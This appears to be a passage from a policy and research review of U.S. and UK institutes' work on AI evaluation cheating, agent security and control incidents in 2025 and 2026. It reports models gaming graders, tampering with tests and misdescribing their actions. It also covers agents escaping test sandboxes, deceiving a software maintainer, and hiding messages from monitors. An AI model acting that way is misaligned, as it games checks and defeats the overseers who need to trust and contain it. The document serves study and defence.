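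The capability, cost and jailbreak results fall under "neither" in the labels used for the institute's earlier work. The hijacking results are indirect evidence about alignment, and the narrative scores are weaker indirect evidence. Other testers have found more direct signs of misbehaviour in these models while studying hacking. The security firm Irregular reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests the model "repeatedly ignored instructions", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) described some of this behaviour as cheating. CAISI's own test logs also contained cheating by both American and Chinese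 models, but its reports on the Chinese models give the scores without mentioning the cheating.

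## The study of models that cheat on tests, December 2025

In December 2025 CAISI published a study by Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman, who had searched its old test logs for models that cheated. The study is the strongest candidate for alignment research published under the CAISI name. The institute's work on jailbreaks and hijacking assumes an attacker, but the tests Hamin and Edelman searched had none, so when a model did something its testers had not wanted, the cause had to be the model, the task or both.

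### Two ways to cheat

Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built the task, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement".

The study divides cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published solution online. This can happen even when a task is newer than the model, because the model finds the answer during the test instead of remembering it from training. In grader gaming, the model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring and gets a high score without fulfilling the task's purpose.

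Other testers had already found both problems. According to CAISI's *Background*, the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many such tests, and scores fell by about 15% when the company blocked the site. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases.

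### Searching the old logs

A log records the instructions an agent received, the messages it wrote, the tools it used and what came back. CAISI had far too many logs to read by hand, so it had language models read them first. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Staff wrote a marking guide for each benchmark, listing the known ways to cheat on it, with examples of what did and did not count. An "other" category caught anything new.
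2. Three language models read each log separately. They also received the original score and the intended solution.
3. Each reviewer reported any cheating it suspected, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. It also marked whether the cheating had led directly to a successful solution.
4. CAISI averaged the reviewers' confidence and kept the cases that averaged 5 or more.
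5. Staff checked every reported case of successful cheating themselves.

The first versions of the guide were deliberately too strict, flagging any use of the internet, for instance, and staff refined it by going through the false alarms. The intended solutions were important because designers of hacking challenges hide the answer in odd places. Without a solution to compare against, the reviewers kept mistaking legitimate discoveries for cheating.

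CAISI calls the resulting rates lower bounds because the human check removed false alarms but could not recover cases that the reviewers had missed. Later work suggests that such misses are common in long logs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that a similar reviewer overlooked cheating deep in logs of more than 100 messages.

### What the search found

CAISI reported that models had cheated successfully on three benchmarks. Cybench is the set of 40 hacking challenges the institute had used since 2024. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real past bugs in open-source software. In CVE-Bench, the agent must attack a server through a particular known security flaw. CAISI used its own version of CVE-Bench, which includes private tasks.

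| Benchmark | How models cheated | Kind | Share of logs | Models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | Solution contamination | 0.3% | GPT-5 (three times), o3 (once) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the software | Solution contamination | 0.1% | o3 (twice) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the fault | Grader gaming | 0.2% | o4-mini (five times) |
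| CVE-Bench, internal version | Caused the required damage without using the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

On SWE-bench, five models tried 498 tasks once each, producing 2,490 logs. The five cases of grader gaming are 0.2% of that total, and the two other cases of cheating are 0.08%. These rates are averages over all five models, but GPT-5, Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 had no successful cheats on this benchmark. All five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini and made up 1% of its attempts.

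Cheating slightly favoured GPT-5 on Cybench, but three cases were too few to explain much of its lead over the Chinese models in the DeepSeek evaluation. All the successful cheats that CAISI attributed to a named model were by American models.

The much higher rate on CVE-Bench is probably due more to the test than to the models. There were only 15 tasks, and several models, including GPT-4o, one of the oldest in the logs, found the same loopholes in a few of them.

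GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a known flaw in a server's software by working out how to write a request that would send the server into an endless loop, after which it would stop responding. The scoring program, however, only checked whether the server was still responding. GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with a never-ending stream of random data, and the program recorded a success. The model had shown that it could disable a server by brute force, which is a much less impressive skill than exploiting a flaw.

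It is less clear that GPT-4o did anything wrong. CAISI's instructions at the time did not state that the agent had to use the specified flaw to bring the server down. A person given the same instructions might have considered flooding the server with data a legitimate, if lazy, solution.

One of o4-mini's cases looks worse. The model had to repair a program in which an internal check failed under certain conditions. The description of the fault suggested how to fix the cause, but the model switched off the check instead, and its submission passed. A real customer would have received a program that still had the fault and no longer gave warning of it.

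### Attempts that failed

CAISI found that models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in one part of the analysis guessed at least one Cybench answer without solving the challenge, some in most of their attempts, but none of the guesses were right. On CVE-Bench, seven models edited their own copy of the target's source code to make it easier to attack, apparently hoping to change the server as well. On SWE-bench, all five models altered the tests used to grade their work, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

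A failed attempt to tamper with tests does not distort a measurement of skill, but it can be as informative about alignment as a successful one. Whether a model tries to tamper depends on the model, and the testers' protections only determine whether the attempt works. Some of those edits might well have appeared in the table above if SWE-bench did not restore its tests.

However, the failed attempts vary widely in how strongly they suggest cheating. Many students guess answers at the end of an exam, and few people would call that dishonest. The models that edited a local copy of the source code may have been confused about which copy mattered. Altering the tests is more troubling, since a programmer who did the same to get paid would be cheating the customer. This was rare, and o4-mini did it most often.

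### Advice to other testers

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that testers search their logs, close loopholes, state the rules clearly and agree on common conditions for each benchmark. CAISI applied much of this advice to its own tests. It decided to run coding tests entirely offline and to limit internet access in hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. It could not cut off access in every test because agents also had legitimate uses for the internet, such as reading documentation.

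CAISI's old rules were too loose on Cybench, where they did not forbid models to look up answers online. On CVE-Bench they were too strict, because they forbade models to look up any more information about the flaw. CAISI considered it reasonable for models to download the target's source code, as human researchers do. The new instructions allow the download, forbid looking up analyses of the flaw, and warn that an agent will fail if it brings down the server by means other than the flaw.

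CAISI also wants testers to enforce their rules, either by discarding results obtained by cheating or by having a language model mark them as failures. Otherwise a model that obeys the rules will score lower than one that ignores them. The need for common conditions became clear during the study. CAISI had been running SWE-bench with internet access while other testers ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading their published logs.

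CAISI announced in a follow-up post, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, that it had contributed its lessons to a joint paper with UK AISI and others. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) turns the approach into a general procedure, from deciding what a search is for to checking the automated reviewer against human judgments and analysing the results. Hamin is the only CAISI author among the paper's 20.

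In their worked example, test scores understated what models could do, whereas cheating overstates it. Models had scored surprisingly badly on hacking challenges, and the researchers found in the logs that the models sometimes refused steps as too dangerous. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many of these refusals, so the researchers built a reviewer that could recognise them from context. Without it, a tester might have mistaken refusals for a lack of skill.

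The paper distinguishes questions about the test from questions about the model, and this distinction is the more useful part for alignment. A tester can search logs for problems with the test, such as missing tools and unclear instructions, and for signs that a model has changed its goal partway through a task or suspects it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues explicitly include propensities among the things log analysis can examine. Alignment researchers could therefore use the tool that CAISI built to protect its scores, with a different marking guide.

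### Cheating as a problem of measurement

CAISI avoided drawing conclusions about the models' aims. Its background discussion said that what matters for a valid test is "the violation of the evaluator's intent, not the question of the model's". CAISI did not try to determine whether a model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was against the rules. It called models' willingness to violate the spirit of their instructions a "separate and important issue" but did not discuss it further. The write-up never mentions misalignment, although a 2026 notice from the institute used the phrase "misaligned objectives".

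This restraint had a good scientific reason. The logs came from tests designed for other purposes, with ambiguous rules and different numbers of attempts for different models, so they were weak evidence for ranking models by honesty. The restraint also suited CAISI's position. A measurement agency can investigate whether its measurements are valid without asking permission, but a study of whether American models could be trusted would have been harder to fit into Lutnick's list of tasks. It is impossible to tell from what Hamin and Edelman wrote whether this second reason influenced them.

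The measurement problem was real in any case, and it has grown. CAISI's cheating rates of under 1% on two of its benchmarks would hardly have changed a score, but seven months later cheating could make a score meaningless. METR (2026), an evaluation group, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete such tasks half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, when the affected attempts were thrown out. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

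CAISI's standards work also addressed validity. In January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidelines meant to make such tests more valid, transparent and reproducible.

### The British study

In July 2026 UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of the same behaviour that began from a different question, "Can you trust an AI model to do what you intended?" The study defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task, or going outside its scope, to reach a goal by a shortcut. The researchers used a language model to search hacking tests of three OpenAI and two Anthropic models for attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. They had not prompted any of the models to cheat.

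Every model that UK AISI tested tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models searched for solutions online, probed the test software for answers, and attacked systems other than the target, including the ones they were running on. One model, given a task that the testers had accidentally made impossible, wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

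These rates are not comparable with CAISI's much lower 0.3% on Cybench, because UK AISI counted attempts while CAISI counted successes. UK AISI also tested newer models on different tasks.

The important difference is that the British researchers also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or against the rules, and examined the reasoning the models had written before they cheated, where they had access to it. When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model's reasoning included the question of whether a planned action would be cheating, and the model then went ahead.

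CAISI's design could not have produced these findings, because a log search that records only what a model did cannot distinguish a misunderstanding from a deliberate violation. Questioning the model and reading its reasoning can sometimes tell them apart. A model that considers a rule and then breaks it must have known the rule, and that is much closer to evidence of an unintended aim than GPT-4o's flood of random data. The questions also test whether a model describes its work honestly to its overseers, which CAISI did not examine.

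In UK AISI's results, some models acknowledged an action but described it as permitted, and UK AISI thinks some of these cases may have been genuine misunderstandings. Missing reasoning is also weak evidence of concealment, because Claude Opus 4.7, for example, decides how much reasoning to write before each action and often writes none. UK AISI said its use of the word "cheating" did not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

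UK AISI found that more capable models did not consistently cheat more, and concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, strongly influence how much it cheats. On the "impossible" benchmarks, however, more capable models had generally cheated more, so the question is not settled. If UK AISI is right, a model's cheating rate partly measures how well its developer's alignment training has worked.

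### What happens when the rules are clear

The ambiguity of CAISI's instructions is the biggest obstacle to reading its results as evidence about models. Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested how much such ambiguity matters. They gave 22 models web search tools and 23 Cybench challenges under three sets of instructions. The first set did not mention cheating. The second told the models to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the answer. The third listed the forbidden actions and warned that anyone caught would automatically fail.

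Under the first set, models tried to cheat on 33% of tasks. The rate fell to 19% under the second and 8.5% under the third, while the number of challenges they solved honestly went up. The rate for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 65% to 9% to zero. A large part of the original cheating therefore came from models that would follow a rule once somebody stated it. A model that uses a search tool when no rule forbids it has arguably not cheated.

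The remaining 8.5% is harder to excuse because those models had been told the rule and the penalty. They also searched the web less and looked for answers inside the test system more, which Kouremetis and colleagues take as a sign that instructions partly redirect the tendency to cheat.

Kouremetis and colleagues also argue that earlier studies, including CAISI's, badly underestimated the problem. With no rule against cheating, 37% of the successful solutions in their study involved it. CAISI's measure was closer to successes with cheating as a share of all runs, which in their study was 78 out of 506, or about 15%, still some 50 times CAISI's 0.3%. They suggest that other testers' standard instructions may have suppressed cheating, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gap on Cybench, because CAISI had not forbidden its models to look up answers there. Newer models, purpose-built search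 tools and a broader definition of cheating are more plausible reasons. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any success whose log contained cheating, while CAISI required the cheating to have produced the solution.

### From gaming a test to misalignment

Grader gaming is a form of specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal terms of a task or score while defeating its purpose. Alignment researchers have studied it for years because training can reinforce it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions to a task, a scoring program rewards some of them, and training strengthens the behavior that led to the reward. If tampering with a test earns the same reward as fixing the program, training strengthens the tampering too, which researchers call reward hacking.

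The model could learn something quite narrow from this, such as a trick that works on one type of programming test. It could learn a broader habit of taking any shortcut that raises a score. Or it could come to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, whatever its user wants. The last would be misalignment in the full sense, but all three could produce identical entries in a test log.

Some experiments test whether models that cheat have learned only a few tricks or something more general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives a model different beliefs about what its grader rewards and measures how far its behaviour shifts to match. Models that had learned to reward hack shifted more than the original models, which suggests that they had learned something more general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained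 models with a grader that was easy to fool. The models learned to cheat and also became more likely to sabotage oversight, but they scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, so the bad behaviour had generalised only partly.

Other evidence suggests that cheating is often a response to circumstances. *CheatBench* (2026) tested nine agents in situations designed to tempt them to cheat, and found that agents that rarely cheated in one kind of task could cheat often in another. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when one sentence of the instructions was changed so that the agent no longer had to beat the best chess programs. A model with a settled aim of winning by any means should not be so easily deterred. However, agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less than the rest.

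*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that if people treat any unintended outcome as evidence of misalignment, the term becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that nobody can test independently. CAISI's definition of cheating would be a poor definition of misalignment for this reason, since it depends on what the testers intended rather than on anything the model could have known.

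By the second half of 2026, though, testers had seen the same pattern cause, or nearly cause, harm outside a benchmark. During a hacking exercise in July, agents in 10 of UK AISI's 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes one agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to pressure its maintainer. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it was trying to finish its task. In some runs, the testers had mistakenly made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. UK AISI is cautious about how far the agent understood that the people were real, and is studying the incident as both an alignment and a security issue.

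In September, Anthropic went further and classed its models' behaviour in several similar incidents as misalignment. It admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of anything so severe, and it added new ones. One of them tests alignment by giving the model a hacking challenge with no permitted solution, the kind of task that would once have been removed from a benchmark as faulty.

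METR draws a more hopeful lesson from open cheating. OpenAI noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, which METR took as a sign that the company would probably catch worse tendencies too. But by the same reasoning, a future fall in detected cheating could be bad news, because the models might have learned to hide it. A count of detected cheats, such as CAISI's, cannot distinguish a model that doesn't cheat from one that hides its cheating.

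### How near the study comes to alignment research

The findings are clearly about unintended behaviour, so under the opening section's labels the study is at least indirect evidence about alignment. CAISI's staff also searched for the tampering deliberately and built a tool to find it.

One could argue from this that the study is direct alignment research, which includes work on detecting unintended aims. CAISI's *Conclusion* (2025) mentions possible exchanges with the development of AI systems that supervise other AI systems in use, which is central to research on control. But CAISI's reviewers relied on having the intended solution, which a monitor watching an agent at work in a company would rarely have. CAISI was also asking whether its scores were valid, and it could answer that without learning anything about what the models were aiming at.

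The study is therefore indirect evidence, though it is the best the institute has published. UK AISI's study is closer to direct research, because UK AISI designed it to test whether models do what people intend and also checked whether the models were honest about it.

CAISI already had much of what it needed for a similar experiment, including the logs, the reviewing tool and two versions of its rules, one vague and one clear. It reported that the clearer rules led its reviewers to raise fewer false alarms, but not whether they made the models cheat less. By running the same models under both versions, CAISI could have tested how models respond to a rule as well as studying faulty tests. Dreadnode's researchers ran that experiment the following year.

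## Misaligned behaviour in guidance on AI agents, 2026

On 8 January 2026, weeks after publishing the cheating study, CAISI asked the public for advice on making AI agents secure. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) listed models that "pursue misaligned objectives" among the risks. NIST's plans, reports and guidelines on agents over the rest of the year gave this risk very uneven attention. NIST covered it most fully in October, after agents from several companies had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

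### Three classes of risk

Agencies often use a request for information to gather evidence before they write guidance. CAISI addressed this one mainly to developers of agents, organisations that deploy them, and computer security researchers, who had until 9 March to reply. It set aside the weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login systems, and concentrated on risks that come from putting a machine learning model inside a system. There were three classes:

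- Hostile data. An attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, as in hijacking, or corrupts the data that developers use to train the model.
- Compromised models. Someone has deliberately put a backdoor in the model.
- Uncompromised models that are dangerous anyway. Nobody has attacked the model, but its behaviour still threatens "confidentiality, availability, or integrity". CAISI's examples were models that game specifications or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives.

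NIST's 12 January announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, describes the third class as actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

Both drafts of the institute's misuse guideline covered deliberate misuse and excluded accidents. In its request, by contrast, CAISI asked respondents not to write about people misusing agents for cyberattacks, and included a class of risk in which nobody intends harm.

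The third class had less support in the document than the first. CAISI cited its own hijacking experiments as evidence for hostile data, but it cited no research on specification gaming, although Hamin and Edelman had just published some. One of the document's questions mentions prompt injection, but none mentions specification gaming or misaligned objectives. Several questions are still relevant to these problems, such as those on how to restrict an agent's environment, monitor it, and undo its unwanted actions. Respondents could discuss deceptive models, but they had to raise the subject themselves.

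### Misalignment as a security threat

Computer security traditionally protects confidentiality (information stays hidden from people with no right to it), integrity (nobody alters information without permission) and availability (systems work when people need them).

An AI agent can damage confidentiality, integrity and availability as a hacker might, even when there is no attacker. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow customer database. The agent might copy the records to a faster outside service (a breach of confidentiality), delete old records to lighten the load (integrity), or take over a server that other staff are using (availability). Each would be a case of specification gaming, because the agent would meet its target in a way the company did not want.

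This way of thinking about misalignment is useful in practice because many security measures work even when no one knows why a system misbehaves. An agent without permission to delete records cannot delete them, whether it was hijacked, confused or pursuing an aim of its own. NIST noted that organisations were already applying the principle of least privilege to agents, giving each one only the access its task requires.

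The security framing also fit the tasks Lutnick had given CAISI in June 2025. The legal basis for the request was somewhat broader, because CAISI cited a law under which NIST supports research on measuring AI systems' safety as well as their "robustness to adversarial attacks".

However, the definition leaves out much of what alignment researchers study. A chatbot that flatters its users to win good ratings is misaligned, but it doesn't leak, alter or break anything. CAISI also excluded chatbots that do not act autonomously, and limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves.

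A subtler omission is work that an agent does badly on purpose. An agent helping with safety research could deliberately ignore promising results without breaking any access rules or tampering with any files. This would be a serious alignment problem but perhaps not a security incident. One could stretch "integrity" to cover the quality of the agent's work, but security staff looking for unauthorised changes would be unlikely to notice anything wrong.

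The definition is also too broad for misalignment, because it covers an agent that deletes a database by mistake as well as one that does so as part of a scheme. Respondents disagreed about which of these problems deserved more attention.

### Scheming, unreliability and collusion

Apollo Research, which had tested o1 for scheming in 2024, concentrated on misaligned aims. Its *NIST RFI* (2026), a summary of its response, recommended faster progress on "the science of scheming" and on tests for misalignment generally. Its first specific request was for ways to handle evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still be dangerous in use. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem, so Apollo wanted research on new methods. It also asked for outside evaluators to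 have enough time and access to design proper tests.

Apollo's second recommendation was research on control, especially monitoring, which it considered practical and potentially very valuable for security. Its third covered places where a loss of control would do the most harm, including defence, critical infrastructure and AI research itself. Apollo was particularly concerned about companies that use agents internally to automate their own research, because those agents may work for months before any outsider tests them. In June, it argued that organisations should treat AI models in such settings as potential insider threats.

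Five researchers at Princeton took the third class in a different direction. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), they argue that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat", because unreliable ones are dangerous enough. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and measured four aspects of reliability:

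- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with faults and with small changes such as a reworded request;
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results.

Their example of inconsistency is an airline's customer service agent that approves the same refund three times out of five. The agent has no hidden aim, but the airline has lost control of its refund policy. Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when someone rephrased a request. Over 18 months, they had become no better at predicting which open-ended tasks they would get right. Larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones, apparently because they had more ways to approach a task.

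The Princeton University researchers estimated that agents working alone in critical settings would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable, and no current agent came close. Even at 99.9%, an agent handling 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once a day.

This evidence gives alignment researchers a reason not to read too much into a single bad act. If an agent deletes a file in one run and not in the next four, it may have no settled tendency to delete files. Repeated runs can also reveal behaviour that a single run would miss. Suppose an agent tampers with its tests in 10% of runs, independently each time. A single run would miss the tampering 90% of the time, and five runs per task, the number the Princeton researchers used, would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Their method could therefore help to measure misaligned behaviour, but rare behaviour would need many more runs.

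Unreliability does not explain everything that testers have found. In UK AISI's study, some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it, which is more than random variation. A model that schemed every time would be perfectly consistent but still not safe. Apollo and the Princeton researchers described different failures that can cause the same damage, and CAISI's third class covers both.

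The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked CAISI to study how agents might behave in groups and outside anyone's control. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, expect agents to achieve "cyberautonomy" before long, meaning they could survive and operate without a human in charge. Such an agent would have to install itself on outside computers, earn money to pay for them, improve itself, copy itself elsewhere and evade attempts to shut it down. Hayum and colleagues wanted CAISI to determine which abilities would be enough for cyberautonomy. They also wanted it to observe agents already deployed, through partnerships with platforms such as OpenClaw, a program that became popular in late January 2026 and lets an agent keep restarting itself and acting for its user.

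They also asked for research on collusion. In one experiment they cite, language models hid messages to each other in ordinary-looking text while equally capable models monitored them, and stronger models hid them better. In another, only 2 of 15 models shared a resource such as a fishing lake without exhausting it. The second result illustrates how agents can do harm together even if none of them is misaligned, much as human fishing fleets can when they overfish.

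Hayum and colleagues also urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable, because it may reveal that an agent has been hijacked or is misbehaving without outside interference. UK AISI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often contained no sign of its forbidden actions, which shows both the limits of this safeguard and why Hayum and colleagues wanted developers to protect it.

### Agent standards and monitoring after release

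CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, while comments were still open. In March it published a report on monitoring that NIST had approved on 13 February. CAISI could not have considered these responses in either case.

The initiative is mainly about adoption and compatibility. NIST says it wants people to adopt agents with confidence, and agents to work securely on their users' behalf and with one another. These aims could cover the third class, since an agent that pursues its own aims is hardly working on its user's behalf. But NIST's short description mentions neither specification gaming nor misaligned objectives.

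Some of CNAS's requests would fit the initiative well, particularly a standard way for agents to prove their identity to each other. This could help investigators trace a misbehaving agent to its developer, but it would not reveal whether an agent was going to misbehave. CNAS also suggested attaching a statement of intentions to each agent so that monitors could compare its conduct with its declared purpose. This comes closer to alignment, although it only works if monitors can recognise departures from that purpose.

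*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) covers model behaviour in more detail. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops that the institute held in April and May 2025, shortly before becoming CAISI. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. NIST numbered the report AI 800-4, in the same series as the misuse guideline.

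Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What monitors check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality |
| Security | Whether it is secure against attacks and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows the relevant rules |
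| Large-scale impacts | Whether it promotes human flourishing |

None of these is specifically about a model's aims. Functionality comes closest, since an agent that games its task is not working as intended. But a monitor checking functionality would usually look for declining performance, and such an agent may appear to perform very well.

The third class remains in the report as a set of difficulties. Rao and colleagues list "identifying deceptive behavior" among the challenges for particular categories. It is fourth in a list that seems to follow the order of the six categories, which would put it under security. They mention flattery among the problems reported in released models. They also note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in real use.

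Apollo wanted CAISI to study this same problem, and Rao and colleagues use it to argue for monitoring models after release. That is reasonable, because a model in real use has less reason to assume it is being tested, but it is incomplete. A model that can recognise a test may also learn to recognise a monitor, and customers will already be using the model by the time a monitor catches it. The report collects problems and experts' opinions but doesn't offer methods for solving the problems. Its participants repeatedly asked for further guidance.

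### The May workshop on incidents

More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on AI incident management on 14 May. The AI Action Plan had instructed NIST and CAISI to help bring AI into standards for incident response. Raunak and Cihon (2026) opened the day with *AI Incident Management*, which quoted that instruction. Peter Cihon of CAISI had also been the contact for the January request.

NIST invited participants to discuss a new kind of incident in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". A morning session covered attacks on AI systems, and the next covered "misuse and malfunction". The afternoon breakout groups used the same division.

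"Malfunction" is probably the nearest the programme came to the third class, but it describes specification gaming poorly. A machine malfunctions when it fails to work as it normally does, whereas an agent that finds an unwanted shortcut to its goal may be pursuing that goal effectively, with no broken part. A slide from In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, has a somewhat better category. It separates intentional incidents, such as backdoors, from unintentional ones, which include "unauthorized decisions" along with user error and discrimination.

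NIST's report on the workshop, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), was published in November and covers attacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". (SI stands for super intelligence, which the government now uses for AI in general.) The phrase "unintended actions" is much closer than NIST's earlier wording to what CAISI had described in January. The report's suggestions for future work include updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, improving monitoring and evidence collection, and clarifying which duties fall on developers, deployers and users.

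### Agents that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, between the workshop and its report, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reported that many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. Security experts said that the test environments had lacked proper technical controls and outside monitoring.

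These incidents were hard to fit into the existing guidance. NIST's advice on cybersecurity incidents is written for incidents in which a computer system is the victim. Here, an AI system was the intruder, and no criminal had directed it. The testers' mistakes made the escapes possible, but they do not fully explain why the AI took advantage of them.

On 16 October, the institute, by then called CAISSI, published guidance on such incidents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

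| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

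The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) explains that the guidance applies especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Testers often work with such models because safeguards can hide what a model can do.

### The model as the source of an incident

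The most important part of the guidance for alignment is its definition of a "control incident", which occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that breach an operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only measures, explicit or implicit, that set the limits of the agent's task or allow people to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action.

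A footnote applies this to the other two classes from January. If an agent acts on a planted instruction or because of a deliberate backdoor, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident. This excludes hostile data and compromised models, leaving almost only the third class. At least for this purpose, the agencies attribute a hijacked agent's actions to the attacker rather than to a failure of the model's own.

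Another footnote distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which an information system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. One can cause the other, as when an agent breaks into an outside company's network. Control incidents can also happen outside computer security, for example if an agent operates machinery without permission, contacts outsiders, or makes unauthorised payments. Exploiting a human's configuration mistake also counts, so an escape is a control incident even if the company's own staff left the test connected to the internet.

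The October definition covers some of what January's left out. In January, CAISI treated misaligned behaviour as a danger to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The October definition depends on whether an agent exceeded its authority, whatever kind of harm followed. An incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation, and the agencies also define near-misses as events that could easily have become control incidents. Under these rules, an agent that disabled its monitor inside a sealed test would count as an incident, and a failed attempt might well count as a near-miss. This is closer to how alignment researchers would treat such behaviour.

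The NSA's own summary, in its press release of 20 October, is narrower. It describes control incidents as significant actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). Its three examples are unauthorised network activity, the removal of sensitive data, and breaking into systems, all familiar to computer security teams. Someone who read only the press release might reasonably conclude that a contained test failure did not need reporting.

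The joint definition still does not cover everything that the cheating study found. When o4-mini switched off a failing check instead of repairing the program, it gamed the task, but it had permission to edit that program. An investigator could say that it broke an implicit policy, or that it merely did bad work within its scope. The definition also does not distinguish between an agent that misunderstood the limits of its task and one that knowingly ignored them. Both would have caused a control incident. This is sensible when the aim is to contain the damage, because the agent has to be stopped immediately and its reasons may take weeks to establish. But whether the agent knew it was exceeding its limits is the main question for anyone trying to find out if the model is misaligned.

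### What the practices ask developers to do

Most of the detailed advice assumes that an agent may work against its operators. Developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses and configuration mistakes, and design their controls accordingly. Unlike the institute's misuse guideline, the October guidance treats the model much like a threat actor, at least during training or testing.

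The preparations include:

- giving each agent only the access it needs, and a list of approved network addresses where possible;
- running agents on equipment that is used once and then wiped or discarded;
- restricting communication between agents so that they cannot coordinate without permission;
- looking for ways an agent could copy its own model or run it where nobody is watching;
- building a means to stop agents quickly.

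The third and fourth of these deal with collusion and with agents that survive outside anyone's control, both dangers that CNAS had raised in March. Another practice is to use independent outside auditors and evaluators, for whom Apollo had wanted better conditions. It is hard to tell how much the responses influenced the guidance, since the summer's escapes alone could have prompted most of this advice.

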